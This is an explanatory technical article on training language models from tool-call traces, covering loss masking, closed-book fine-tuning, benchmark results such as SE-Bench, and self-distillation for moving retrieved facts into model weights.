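# Training language models on tool-call traces: moving retrieved facts into the weights, and what happens when the tool is wrong

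## Tool calls, traces and the two places a fact can be kept

A language model is a program that continues text. Many models can send requests to outside software, such as a search engine, a database or a simulator, and use the results in their answers. Developers keep records of these look-ups and train models on them. After some kinds of this training, a model can state a fact that it previously had to look up, a change researchers call internalisation. *SE-Bench* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a software engineer who starts out with a new library's documentation open and, after enough practice, writes the code without it.

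Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the Claude models, a token is roughly 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software around it picks one, and the process repeats. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights (or parameters) are numbers, usually billions of them, which training adjusts and which then stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text available to the model at that moment, including instructions, the user's question and any documents someone has pasted in. Anthropic describes the context window as a "working memory", separate from the text the model trained on.

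A fact can be kept in a model's context or in its weights. The model can copy a chief executive's name from the context if it appears there; otherwise, it can produce the name only if training has left some trace of it in the weights. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) calls these token-level and parametric memory, and also describes a third, "latent" form. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone.

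### A tool call, step by step

A tool call is a structured request that a model writes and outside software executes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything itself. The sequence goes like this:

1. An application sends the model the user's question, together with a list of the available tools and the arguments each one takes.
2. The model writes a request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, and then stops.
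3. The application reads the request and runs the operation.
4. The application adds the tool's output to the context and calls the model again.
5. The model writes its answer, or another request, in which case the loop continues.

OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes essentially the same loop.

The full record of one task is a trace. Here is an invented one, about a fictional ferry company and a fictional company register.

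| Part of the trace | Origin | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Question | User | Who heads Tarnholt Ferries? |
| Reasoning | Model | The company register should list the chief executive. |
| Tool call | Model | `company_register(name="Tarnholt Ferries")` |
| Tool output | Register | `chief executive: Marta Quill; entry dated 14 March 2026` |
| Final answer | Model | Marta Quill heads Tarnholt Ferries. |

The answer repeats the name and drops the date.

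Papers on agents often say "trajectory" where others say "trace". Hu and colleagues write it as

$$\tau = (s_0, o_0, a_0, s_1, o_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T),$$

where $s$ is the state of the outside world, $o$ is what the model receives and $a$ is what the model does. In the ferry example, $o_0$ is the question, $a_0$ is the request to the register, $o_1$ is the register's reply and $a_1$ is the final answer. The model produced only the $a$ terms. Once the trace becomes training data, though, it is all one run of tokens, and somebody has to decide whether the model should learn to predict the parts it did not write.

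### Two ways to train on a trace

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a finished text and adjusts the weights so that the text becomes more probable, token by token. The quantity it reduces, the loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. Pretraining, the first and much larger stage of training, uses the same loss on a huge body of general text. What changes in SFT is mostly the data. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives the example of a model fresh from pretraining that meets the question "What is the capital of France?" and may well continue with more questions about capitals. After SFT on questions with answers, it replies that the capital is Paris. Trainers usually leave the prompt out of the sum by means of a loss mask, a list of zeros and ones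 that says which tokens count.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own attempts and a reward scores them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the family of methods most common for language models to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes action $a$ more likely in situation $s$, and $\Psi$ measures how well things went. Training makes the action more likely when $\Psi$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose the model tries the Tarnholt question ten times. In six attempts it queries the register and names Quill, and in four it guesses a name and gets it wrong. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the six more likely. With multi-step tool use, the reward is often a single score for the whole attempt, given only at the end.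 This kind of RL never shows the model a correct text to imitate, so the model can learn only from what it already produces at least some of the time.

### Closed-book and open-book

A closed-book test checks whether a fact is in the model's weights by asking about it without giving the model access to the source. In an open-book test, the model has the source text in its context or can search for it. Training is also called open-book when the source text is in the prompt while the weights are updated, and closed-book when it isn't.

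The exam analogy comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer's *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020). They fine-tuned versions of T5, a Google language model, to answer questions without any supporting text. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries, the version with 220 million parameters scored 25.9% and the one with 11 billion scored 32.6%. The best open-book system in their comparison scored 41.5%. The automatic scoring also rejected some correct free-form answers. When they read 150 answers it had marked wrong, only 62% were actually wrong.

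In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) ran a cleaner comparison using nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text is public, so they could pick out questions whose answers appear somewhere in that text. On the Natural Questions part of this set, a model with 2.2 billion parameters got 25.0% right closed-book and 50.3% right with the relevant passage in front of it. The second figure assumes a perfect search, since the researchers supplied the passage. Although every answer had been in the training data, the model failed to produce three out of four of them closed-book. For the larger models in the family, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than fifty documents as for answers found in one to five. These percentages will not carry over to bigger models, but a fact about Tarnholt Ferries that appears in a single trace would count as rare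 by this measure.

### What a trace can teach

Training on the Tarnholt trace could teach a model at least three things, and they are easy to run together.

Training on traces could teach the model when to call a tool, how to format the request, and how to use the reply. This is what most developers want from traces. Lambert writes in *Tool Use and Function Calling* that SFT on traces teaches the model basic formatting and which tool to choose, while RL suits long tasks in which success depends on a series of calls. Anthropic reports that it trained Claude on thousands of successful traces that use its own standard tools for jobs like editing files and running shell commands, and that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

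A model can also learn from traces which tools exist, which the application normally has to list in every prompt. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues, 2026) describes moving such a list into the weights for an industrial maintenance benchmark with 23 tools. The tool descriptions took up about 2,200 of the prompt's 2,400 tokens. A larger model with access to the descriptions wrote training examples, and two small models were trained on these with the descriptions removed. The prompt shrank to about 128 tokens. On a 0-to-1 score for picking the right tools, one fine-tuned model reached 0.635 without the list. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 0.47 with the list and zero without it. The comparison with 0.47 somewhat favors the fine-tuned model, because the original had not practiced writing plans in the required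 format. The test also covered only 30 scenarios. Still, the rise from zero means that the tool names got into the weights. The method assumes a fixed list, so adding a tool requires more training.

The third thing a model can learn from a trace is the content the tool returned, in this case that Marta Quill heads Tarnholt Ferries. Internalisation of tool outputs concerns this content. This kind of learning can occur without the other two, and vice versa. For example, a model might learn to query the register flawlessly but be unable to identify Quill when the register is offline, while another might name her immediately but fail to recall that the register exists.

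### Toolformer

The best-known early attempt to train a model on its own tool calls, *Toolformer* (2023), was about the first of these skills. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues wanted a model to learn when and how to use tools without thousands of human-labelled examples. They started with GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a large body of web text, and five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a calendar and a translator.

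GPT-J first read a few handwritten examples and proposed calls at points in the web text where one might help. Software ran every proposed call. A filter then threw out the calls whose results made no difference to predicting the words that followed. For a call at position $i$, the filter computed a weighted loss over the rest of the text,

$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j \ge i} w_{j-i} \log p(x_j \mid z, x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1}),$$

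where $z$ is extra text placed at the front. It did this with the call and its result as $z$, with the call alone, and with nothing. A call survived if including the result brought the loss below the better of the other two by at least a set threshold, 1.0 for most tools. The weights $w$ drop to zero after five tokens, so the result had to help with the words immediately after it. A reduction of 1.0 means that those words became, on a weighted average, about 2.7 times as probable.

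One of the web texts gave the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometers. GPT-J proposed a call to the question-answering system for that length just before the figure, and the system returned "6,853 km". The loss fell by 2.08, well above the threshold. Schick and colleagues inserted the calls that met the threshold, along with their results, into the original texts and fine-tuned GPT-J on them with the standard next-token objective. They don't mention masking the results.

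The Toolformer paper includes a test relevant to storing facts in the weights, although that was not its goal. It compares Toolformer, with its tools switched off, to a GPT-J model trained on the same web text without any tool calls in it.

| Accuracy (%) | Same text, no calls | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 33.2 | 34.9 | 53.5 |
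| Natural Questions | 12.2 | 12.6 | 17.7 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic problems) | 9.6 | 14.8 | 40.4 |

With the tools off, most of the gain disappears. Some of it remains in arithmetic, and Schick and colleagues suspect that the many worked examples of calculator calls improved the model's own sums. Almost none remains on factual questions. But the test questions did not target the facts that the tools had returned during training, and in cases like the Nile the inserted result only repeated what the web text already said, so this does not prove that models fail to learn facts from tool results. The filter also could not check whether a result was true. If the tool and the web page had agreed on a wrong length for the Nile, the call would have passed just as easily.

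### Why store what a tool returned

Even when a model can call the register at any time, putting the register's contents into its weights can save time, computation and memory. Every tool call adds at least one round trip between the model and the outside software. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) reports that, on questions requiring several facts, a small model making 1.72 searches per question took about 1.8 seconds, while a differently trained version making 2.47 searches took about 3.1. The versions may differ in other ways too, such as how much they write, so the extra searches may not explain the whole gap. Roberts and colleagues pointed out that their closed-book model saved computation and memory by skipping both the search through a large collection and the reading of a long document. And a model small enough to run on a laptop or a phone may have no connection to the register at all.

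All of this assumes that the tool was right when it produced the trace, and that its answer will stay right for as long as people use the model. The register's entry on Tarnholt Ferries is dated 14 March 2026. If Quill resigns in May, a clerk changes one line and every later query returns her successor. A model that has learned the old entry can keep naming Quill, and it has no corresponding line to edit. Roberts and colleagues warned in 2020 that their approach offered no way to explicitly update or remove a fact once it was in the weights.

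## What ordinary training on traces puts into the weights

Most developers who train on traces exclude the tool's output from the loss, so the model sees that output during training but isn't trained to predict it. By design, this does little to store what tools return in the weights. Some retrieved facts still get in because the model repeats them in its own words, which the loss does include. Traces also contain facts that didn't come from a tool.

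### The mask in supervised fine-tuning

Masking adds one factor to the SFT loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for everything else. Here is the mask for the Tarnholt trace, with words and punctuation marks standing in for tokens.

| Part of the trace | Tokens | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who · heads · Tarnholt · Ferries · ? | 0 0 0 0 0 |
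| Reasoning | The · company · register · should · list · the · chief · executive · . | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Tool call | company_register · ( · name · = · " · Tarnholt · Ferries · " · ) | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Tool output | chief · executive · : · Marta · Quill · ; · entry · dated · 14 · March · 2026 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Final answer | Marta · Quill · heads · Tarnholt · Ferries · . | 1 1 1 1 1 1 |

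The loss counts 24 of the 40 tokens. The model isn't trained to predict a token marked zero, but the token stays in the context, so the model can still see "Quill" in the register's reply, marked zero, when it predicts "Quill" in the answer, marked one. The date of the entry appears only once, marked zero, so anything the model learns from this trace about who heads Tarnholt Ferries won't include the date.

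Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the same rule for agents that use websites: train on the reasoning, the tool calls and the final answer, and mask the user's messages, the system instructions and everything a tool returns. Polonuer, Vittor and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval*. They recorded GPT-4.1 searching three large databases of linked entities and trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on the traces. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and here GPT-4.1 was the teacher and Qwen3-8B the student. After training, the student's top-ranked result was correct 26.6 percentage points more often on a database of academic papers and 7.0 points more often on one of Amazon products. The student had the search tools in every test, so these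 gains are in how well it searches.

Masks can also fail without anyone noticing. Verma describes a case with Qwen3.5, whose chat template (the rules for turning a conversation into one text) lacks the markers that a popular training library uses to find the model's own tokens. Some versions of the library stop with an error, but others return a mask of all zeros, so the run trains on nothing while the loss curve may look plausible. A developer who switches masking off to get around this trains the model on everything, including tool outputs. Verma advises checking the mask before training, including decoding one example to see which words count toward the loss.

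### The mask in reinforcement learning

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Qwen models to answer questions with a Wikipedia search tool. An attempt earned a reward only if its final answer matched the reference answer exactly. Their main method was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard RL algorithm, with an objective that skips the retrieved text:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_{t:\, I(y_t)=1} \min\big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\right], \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

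Here $x$ is the question and $y$ is the whole attempt, including search results. The mask $I(y_t)$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for retrieved ones. The advantage $A_t$ corresponds to $\Psi$ in Lambert's formula. The ratio $r_t$ is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the attempt. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio further than $\epsilon$ from 1, where Jin and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. They also tried GRPO, another RL algorithm. Its objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and they masked retrieved tokens in that penalty too.

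Without the mask, this objective would also change the probability of retrieved text based on the advantage, which depends on how the attempt turned out and not on whether the text is true. If the model retrieved the correct register entry but misread it and named the wrong person, training would tend to make the words of that entry less probable. If the model retrieved a false entry and happened to answer correctly anyway, the false entry would become more probable. Removing the mask from RL would therefore be a poor way to store facts.

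### Why developers mask, and what it gains them

The most common reason for leaving retrieved tokens out of the loss is stability. Jin and colleagues write that optimizing them can cause "unintended learning dynamics". *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that document tokens may add noise because the model being trained doesn't write or control them.

Verma's reason is that an agent that learns to predict tool outputs may start inventing them, filling in a price or a confirmation page instead of calling the tool and reading the real one. The loss falls smoothly while this happens, so the dashboard shows no sign of the problem. This reason seems right for prices and confirmation pages, where there is nothing stable to learn. But a model that has internalised a fact does much the same thing when it names Quill without querying the register. That is a fault only if the name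 is wrong or out of date.

Both RL papers tested training without the mask, in quite different setups. Jin and colleagues used real Wikipedia passages. Sun and colleagues replaced the search engine during training with a second language model that made up search results, some useful and some deliberately unhelpful. In their run with Llama-3.2-3B, the chance of unhelpful results rose from 25% to 50% as training went on. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question sets.

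| Model | Source | With mask (%) | Without mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jin and colleagues | 43.1 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Jin and colleagues | 30.3 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Sun and colleagues | 36.07 | 34.53 |

The mask helped in all three cases, but by very different amounts. For the 7B model, the gap is 8.8 points and appears on every question set. For the smaller Qwen model, the unmasked version did slightly better on two of the seven sets, both of which have questions that need several facts. Sun and colleagues call their drop significant, but it is only 1.5 points and the table gives no spread across repeated runs, so I wouldn't rely on it much.

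These figures all measure accuracy with search available, not how many facts each model stored. An unmasked model might have learned thousands of Wikipedia sentences and still score lower here because it had become worse at searching. A direct test would turn the search engine off and ask both versions about passages they retrieved during training. Neither paper reports such a test.

### How facts get in anyway

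The mask covers what the tool returns, but not what the model then writes about it. In a long trace, the model may write the same fact several times. In one trace printed by Jin and colleagues, the question asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. The first search returns a page about the perfume, which names Britney Spears. The model writes her name in its reasoning and in its next query, and the second search returns her birthplace. The model then writes "McComb, Mississippi" four times: twice in its reasoning, once in a further query to check the location, and once as the answer. Training on this trace with a mask like theirs would include all four in the loss.

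How much of this ends up as parametric knowledge is another matter. When the model predicts "Quill" in the final answer, the register's reply is still in the context, and copying the name is easy. The gradient reflects this. Write $z$ for the raw score the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities, and $p$ for the resulting probability. The loss on that token then changes with the score as

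$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1 - p).$$

Training pushes the model less strongly toward a token that is already easy to predict. Suppose the model gives "Quill" a probability of 0.98 when the register's reply is in the prompt and 0.0001 when it isn't. The push is 0.02 in the first case and almost 1 in the second, about fifty times as large. These probabilities are invented, but a name that appears a few words earlier is very easy to predict. Some of the small push probably goes into making the model better at copying, which doesn't help when the register is unavailable. This is the basic reason to remove the tool's output from the prompt during training, as some methods in the next section do.

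The same factor of $1-p$ appears in RL, because RL also uses the gradient of a log-probability. So leakage through the model's own words is real but should be weak for any single trace, though it can add up when many traces contain the same fact. Toolformer's near-flat score on factual questions with its tools off is at least consistent with this.

In *R-Search*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) require the model to write out the relevant evidence after it finishes searching and before it answers, and they instruct it to keep the original wording. The mask excludes the retrieved documents from the training loss but includes the evidence, because the model wrote it. A sentence from Wikipedia can therefore appear twice in the same trace, masked where the search engine returned it and trained on where the model copied it out.

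The evidence also gets its own reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from another family, receives the question and the evidence and tries to answer. The reward is higher the closer its answer is to the reference. This is a useful filter for evidence that leads a reader to the expected answer, but it doesn't check the evidence against the source.

Zhao and colleagues aim to make the model better at selecting and combining what it retrieves, and they don't claim to store facts. Dropping the evidence step lowered the average score (word overlap with the reference answer) over seven question sets by about 3.2 points for a 3B model and 1.4 points for a 7B model. That comparison removes the evidence and its rewards together, so it can't isolate the effect of training on the evidence tokens. The models also had search throughout. Because the model writes the evidence with the documents still in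 view, the small-gradient problem applies here too.

### Facts the teacher already knew

When a teacher model writes the traces, some of the facts in them come from its own weights. For example, the teacher might have begun its reasoning on the ferry question with "Tarnholt Ferries, founded in 1962, should be in the company register." No tool returned that year, and the student can't copy it from anywhere else in its context. Its mask is 1 because it is in a reasoning step. By the arithmetic above, training pushes the student much harder toward "1962" than toward "Quill". Ordinary training on a teacher's traces may therefore store what the teacher remembered more readily than what the tool returned. I don't know of a direct measurement of this, but it follows from how the loss works.

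Teacher models already know much of what they are supposed to look up. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows*, studied traces for "deep search", where a model works through many web pages to answer one question. Their pipeline starts from a seed entity, follows web links to related ones, and builds a question from what it finds. They gave three teacher models 300 such questions each, without tools. They also asked each teacher whether it knew the seed entity well enough to answer detailed questions about it.

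| Teacher | Correct without tools, seed entity familiar (%) | Correct without tools, seed entity unfamiliar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 84.24 | 57.04 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.29 | 27.04 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44.06 | 35.81 |

Kimi-K3 answered more than half the questions correctly even when it reported no knowledge of the starting entity. One explanation is that the teacher may have recalled facts about other entities along the path. Making the path longer did not reliably make questions harder to answer from memory. GLM-5.1's accuracy without tools rose with longer paths, perhaps because they gave the pipeline more chances to reach well-known entities.

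A teacher that answers correctly without tools doesn't necessarily rely on memory when it has them. Liu and colleagues worry that a teacher already able to guess the answer will search less and mostly look for confirmation. They rebuilt the questions using only entities the teacher reported as unfamiliar. After this screening, Kimi-K3's traces averaged 31.0 turns, up from 25.5. On 130 questions from BrowseComp, a test of hard web research, students trained on screened traces scored 6.15 to 8.46 points higher, depending on the teacher, than students trained on the same number of unscreened traces. Because the screening changed the questions, other differences between the two sets may have contributed to these results.

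Those students could search during the test, so this result also reflects searching skill. The main consequence for stored facts is that their origin becomes hard to trace. A developer can check the final answer against the tool outputs in the log, but a date that the teacher mentioned in passing may not have come from any tool output.

When traces aren't filtered for correctness, the student trains on the teacher's wrong final answers just as it does on the right ones, because both have a mask of 1. Liu and colleagues kept traces that ended in a wrong answer, and GLM-5.1 got only about 65% of the screened questions right even with search. Polonuer and colleagues didn't filter either, because they wanted a method that works without reference answers.

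### Knowledge of the tools themselves

The list of available tools normally sits in the system instructions, where the mask is 0. In ordinary training, the model therefore reads tool descriptions without having to predict them, much as it does with tool outputs. It does have to predict the calls, so it is still trained to produce tool names and argument names, but with the list in its context.

Shemla and colleagues changed both of these conditions in their study of 23 industrial maintenance tools. They removed the catalogue from the training prompts and put its contents into the text the model had to predict. About 500 training examples covered which server each tool belongs to, which arguments it takes, and how to tell apart two tools with nearly identical names. Roughly 1,200 more paired a maintenance request with a finished plan. That comes to around 75 examples per tool, compared with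 one trace for Marta Quill, and many plans use more than one tool.

The best run scored 0.65 for picking the right tools, and another run with the same settings scored the 0.635 reported earlier. A language model graded their plans 3.88 and 3.60 on a scale from 1 to 5, so some of the differences in this study are due to chance. The untrained model with the catalogue got 2.88, well below both.

Shemla and colleagues stored the catalogue in an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. They trained it with QLoRA, a method that freezes the original weights. For the larger of their two models, the adapter amounted to about 0.63% of the parameters. Planning quality peaked at a middle adapter size and fell when they doubled it. They also found a trade-off between planning quality and accuracy on 100 general multiple-choice questions, so learning the catalogue could weaken some of the model's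 other abilities. Because the original weights never change, a developer can recover the original model by removing the adapter.

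## Training with the tool's output removed from the prompt

During training, a model can predict "Quill" by copying it from the register's reply in its prompt. If the trainer deletes the reply but keeps the answer as the target, the loss can fall only if the weights change so that the model assigns "Quill" a higher probability given the question alone.

| | Open-book training | Closed-book training |
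|---|---|---|
| Prompt (mask 0) | Who heads Tarnholt Ferries? `company_register(name="Tarnholt Ferries")` chief executive: Marta Quill; entry dated 14 March 2026 | Who heads Tarnholt Ferries? |
| Target (mask 1) | Marta Quill heads Tarnholt Ferries. | Marta Quill heads Tarnholt Ferries. |

In the earlier example, the probability of "Quill" was 0.98 with the tool's reply in the prompt and 0.0001 without it. The open-book loss on that token is therefore −log 0.98, or about 0.02, which leaves training almost nothing to improve. The closed-book loss is −log 0.0001, or about 9.2.

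The closed-book version removes both the tool call and the reply. If the trainer deleted only the reply, the example would show a call followed immediately by an answer, and the model might learn to answer without waiting for the register. Deleting the reply also removes the date of the entry, so a trainer who wants the model to learn the date has to write it into the answer.

### SE-Bench: a library with new names

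Yuan and colleagues built SE-Bench to test closed-book training on knowledge that no model could already have. They gave meaningless names to 268 functions from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. For example, `numpy.mean`, which computes an average, became `zwc.kocito`. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the documentation to match. The new library also wraps its data in its own type, so a model can't avoid the new names by using the shortcuts built into ordinary NumPy arrays.

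Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short programming problems for the original functions, and the researchers kept a problem only if three other models all solved it with ordinary NumPy. This left 718 training tasks, each built around one function, and 699 test tasks, of which 259 need one function and 440 need several. A solution counts only if it passes every test case, gets its result from the renamed library and never imports NumPy. Without documentation, untrained Qwen3-8B solved none of the test tasks, even with 64 attempts at each.

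Qwen3-8B generated the training data by solving the training tasks with the relevant documentation in its prompt. Open-book SFT trained the model on these solutions with the documentation left in the prompt. Closed-book SFT trained it on the same solutions with the documentation removed. Neither model had documentation during the test.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | One function (%) | Several functions (%) |
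|---|---|---|
| Open-book SFT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Closed-book SFT | 39.6 | 11.6 |
| RL alone, open-book or closed-book | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Closed-book SFT, then RL | 54.4 | 17.9 |

These are averages over five attempts per task. The four other models the researchers tried also scored zero after open-book SFT, but scored between 16.9% and 50.6% on single-function tasks after closed-book SFT.

Open-book SFT probably stored a little knowledge despite its score of zero, but too little to use. A function name is either right or wrong, so a model could raise the probability of `kocito` from one in a billion to one in ten thousand and still fail every task.

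The closed-book model still did better when Yuan and colleagues repeated the test with the documentation restored, which is how the open-book model had trained. If closed-book SFT had won the first test because its training prompts looked like the test prompts, the open-book model should have won this one. Knowing the names helps even with the documentation in the prompt, because untrained Qwen3-8B often wrote `zwc.mean` instead of the documented name.

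With documentation in its prompt, untrained Qwen3-8B scored 85.3% on single-function tasks. This score is pass@64, which counts a task as solved if any of 64 attempts works. The 39.6% is a different measure, so the 85.3% should not be read as its ceiling. A model that succeeds on one attempt in twenty would score 5% on average and about 96% on pass@64.

Training on more distinct questions improved learning, but adding more recorded solutions to the same question made little difference. The method also doesn't depend on carefully prepared tasks, since closed-book SFT still reached 22.5% when Qwen3-8B generated the practice problems itself from the documentation.

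SE-Bench covers only code, and Yuan and colleagues list factual knowledge as an extension. One reason to expect similar behavior with facts is that the link between averages and the word `kocito` is about as arbitrary as the link between Tarnholt Ferries and Marta Quill.

### Why reinforcement learning stored nothing

A model that has never seen `kocito` won't write it, so ordinary RL has no successful attempts to reward. SE-Bench avoided this problem in its closed-book RL by letting the model write its attempts with the documentation in view and removing the documentation only for the update, but the model still scored zero.

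To find out why, Yuan and colleagues changed the RL run until it was nearly the same as SFT, then restored the usual settings one at a time.

| Closed-book RL on Qwen3-8B | One function (%) | Several functions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT-like version | 51.0 | 9.4 |
| With the usual lower learning rate | 31.7 | 1.4 |
| With the usual smaller batches | 31.7 | 0.2 |
| With clipping | 0 | 0 |
| With GRPO's advantages | 0 | 0 |

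Clipping limits large changes in a token's probability. This is sensible when a model is refining something it can already do, but learning a new name requires a much larger change. If the probability of `kocito` starts at one in a million and can rise by at most 20% per round, it takes at least 72 rounds to reach one half.

GRPO's advantages do harm in another way. GRPO compares each attempt with the average for the same task, so attempts below the average get a negative advantage and training makes their tokens less probable. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these negative updates erase weak associations before they can stabilize, though they leave the exact mechanism open. One plausible explanation is that a failed program may use the right function name and go wrong somewhere else, so the update makes the right name less probable too.

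Neither result rules out RL in principle, but the version that worked raises the log-probability of correct solutions and ignores incorrect ones, which amounts to SFT on the correct solutions.

RL did help after closed-book SFT had stored the names, raising the score from 39.6% to 54.4%. The researchers had a language model classify 100 failures from before RL and 100 from after. The share caused by invented array methods, such as `.tolist()`, fell from 37% to 10%. For example, the trained model now used Python's built-in `sum` instead of calling a nonexistent `.sum()` method. The shares caused by wrong function names and wrong parameters did not fall much, so most of the improvement seems to come from working around gaps in what the model had stored.

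Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling*, report an apparently opposite result, that RL beats SFT for "internalization". RL raised Qwen3-8B's average on a tool-calling benchmark from 46.00 to 48.25. However, Hao and Jin's team kept retrieved examples of successful tool use in the prompt during training, and the model could also retrieve examples during the test. The model was learning to use examples it could see, so it had no new names to memorise.

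### A teacher that can see the source

Closed-book SFT trains the model on one fixed answer. Self-distillation uses a more detailed target, the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token when the source is in its prompt. Training pushes the same model to match those probabilities without the source.

Write $x$ for the question, $c$ for the source, here the register's entry, and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer written so far. The teacher predicts the next token with $\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})$ and the student with $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$. A standard measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

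$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)} = \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log \pi_T(v) - \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log \pi_\theta(v).$$

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the student's weights, so training affects only the second. The second sum is the SFT loss with the single correct token replaced by a weighted average over all tokens. If the teacher were certain of one token, the second sum would equal the SFT loss for that token.

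The derivative with respect to the student's raw score $z_v$ for a token is

$$\frac{\partial D_t}{\partial z_v} = \pi_\theta(v) - \pi_T(v).$$

For "Quill" this is 0.0001 − 0.98, which is a strong push upward. For "Ferries" after "Tarnholt", the teacher and student both assign a probability near 1, so there is almost no push. The training signal therefore comes mostly from words that are predictable given the source but not from the question alone.

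The full loss averages this gap over the positions in an answer and over many answers. Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, write it in a form that leaves open which model produces those answers:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{gen}}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_t\right].$$

Some methods use the reverse KL divergence, which swaps teacher and student in the formula. Forward KL, the version above, penalises a student that gives too little probability to a token with high probability under the teacher, while reverse KL penalises a student that gives probability to tokens with low probability under the teacher. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes reverse KL as usually preferred for language models. Its drawback for new facts is that it weights each token by the student's own probability.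 The student gives "Quill" hardly any, so the training signal that directly raises the name's probability starts out very small.

### How well self-distillation stores documents

A simpler approach is to train the model to predict the source text itself, which is roughly what happens when a developer includes tool outputs in the SFT loss. Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025), in *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*, compared this with self-distillation. They stored each document in its own small adapter and trained the student to match the teacher's internal activations as well as its predictions. They tested the methods on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, where guessing gives 25%.

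Llama-3.1 8B scored 27.8% closed-book before training and 27.0% after training to predict the documents' text. Self-distillation on the same text raised the score to 31.1%. Self-distillation on summaries and question–answer pairs that the model had written from each document raised it to 39.0%.

Much of that gain comes from the rewritten material. In a separate comparison on QuALITY, ordinary next-token training on a mix of summaries, questions and descriptions of how entities relate scored 36.6%, while self-distillation on the same mix scored 40.0%. If a developer's log is full of register entries, turning them into varied questions may matter more than the choice of loss.

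Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested a method they call SDFT on facts that were new to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended, and generated questions and answers about them. They also wrote indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year, to see whether the model could use the facts in a new setting.

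| Method | All details correct (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 |
| Next-token training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

SDFT scored within two points of a model that always had the right article in its prompt. Its 18-point lead over SFT on indirect questions suggests that SFT tied some facts too closely to the questions used in training. The low score for training on the articles is harder to interpret because the question–answer data was about five times as large as the articles, so the two methods differed in the amount of text as well as its format.

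Self-distillation with SDFT needed about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long, because the student has to write answers during training. It also depends on the teacher using the source well. On a chemistry task, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion.

The student can also learn phrases that make sense only for the teacher. Some of Shenfeld and colleagues' models began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. A model trained this way on the Tarnholt entry might produce answers that refer to consulting the register when it had answered from memory. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss mostly removed such phrases, though the researchers call this a heuristic fix.

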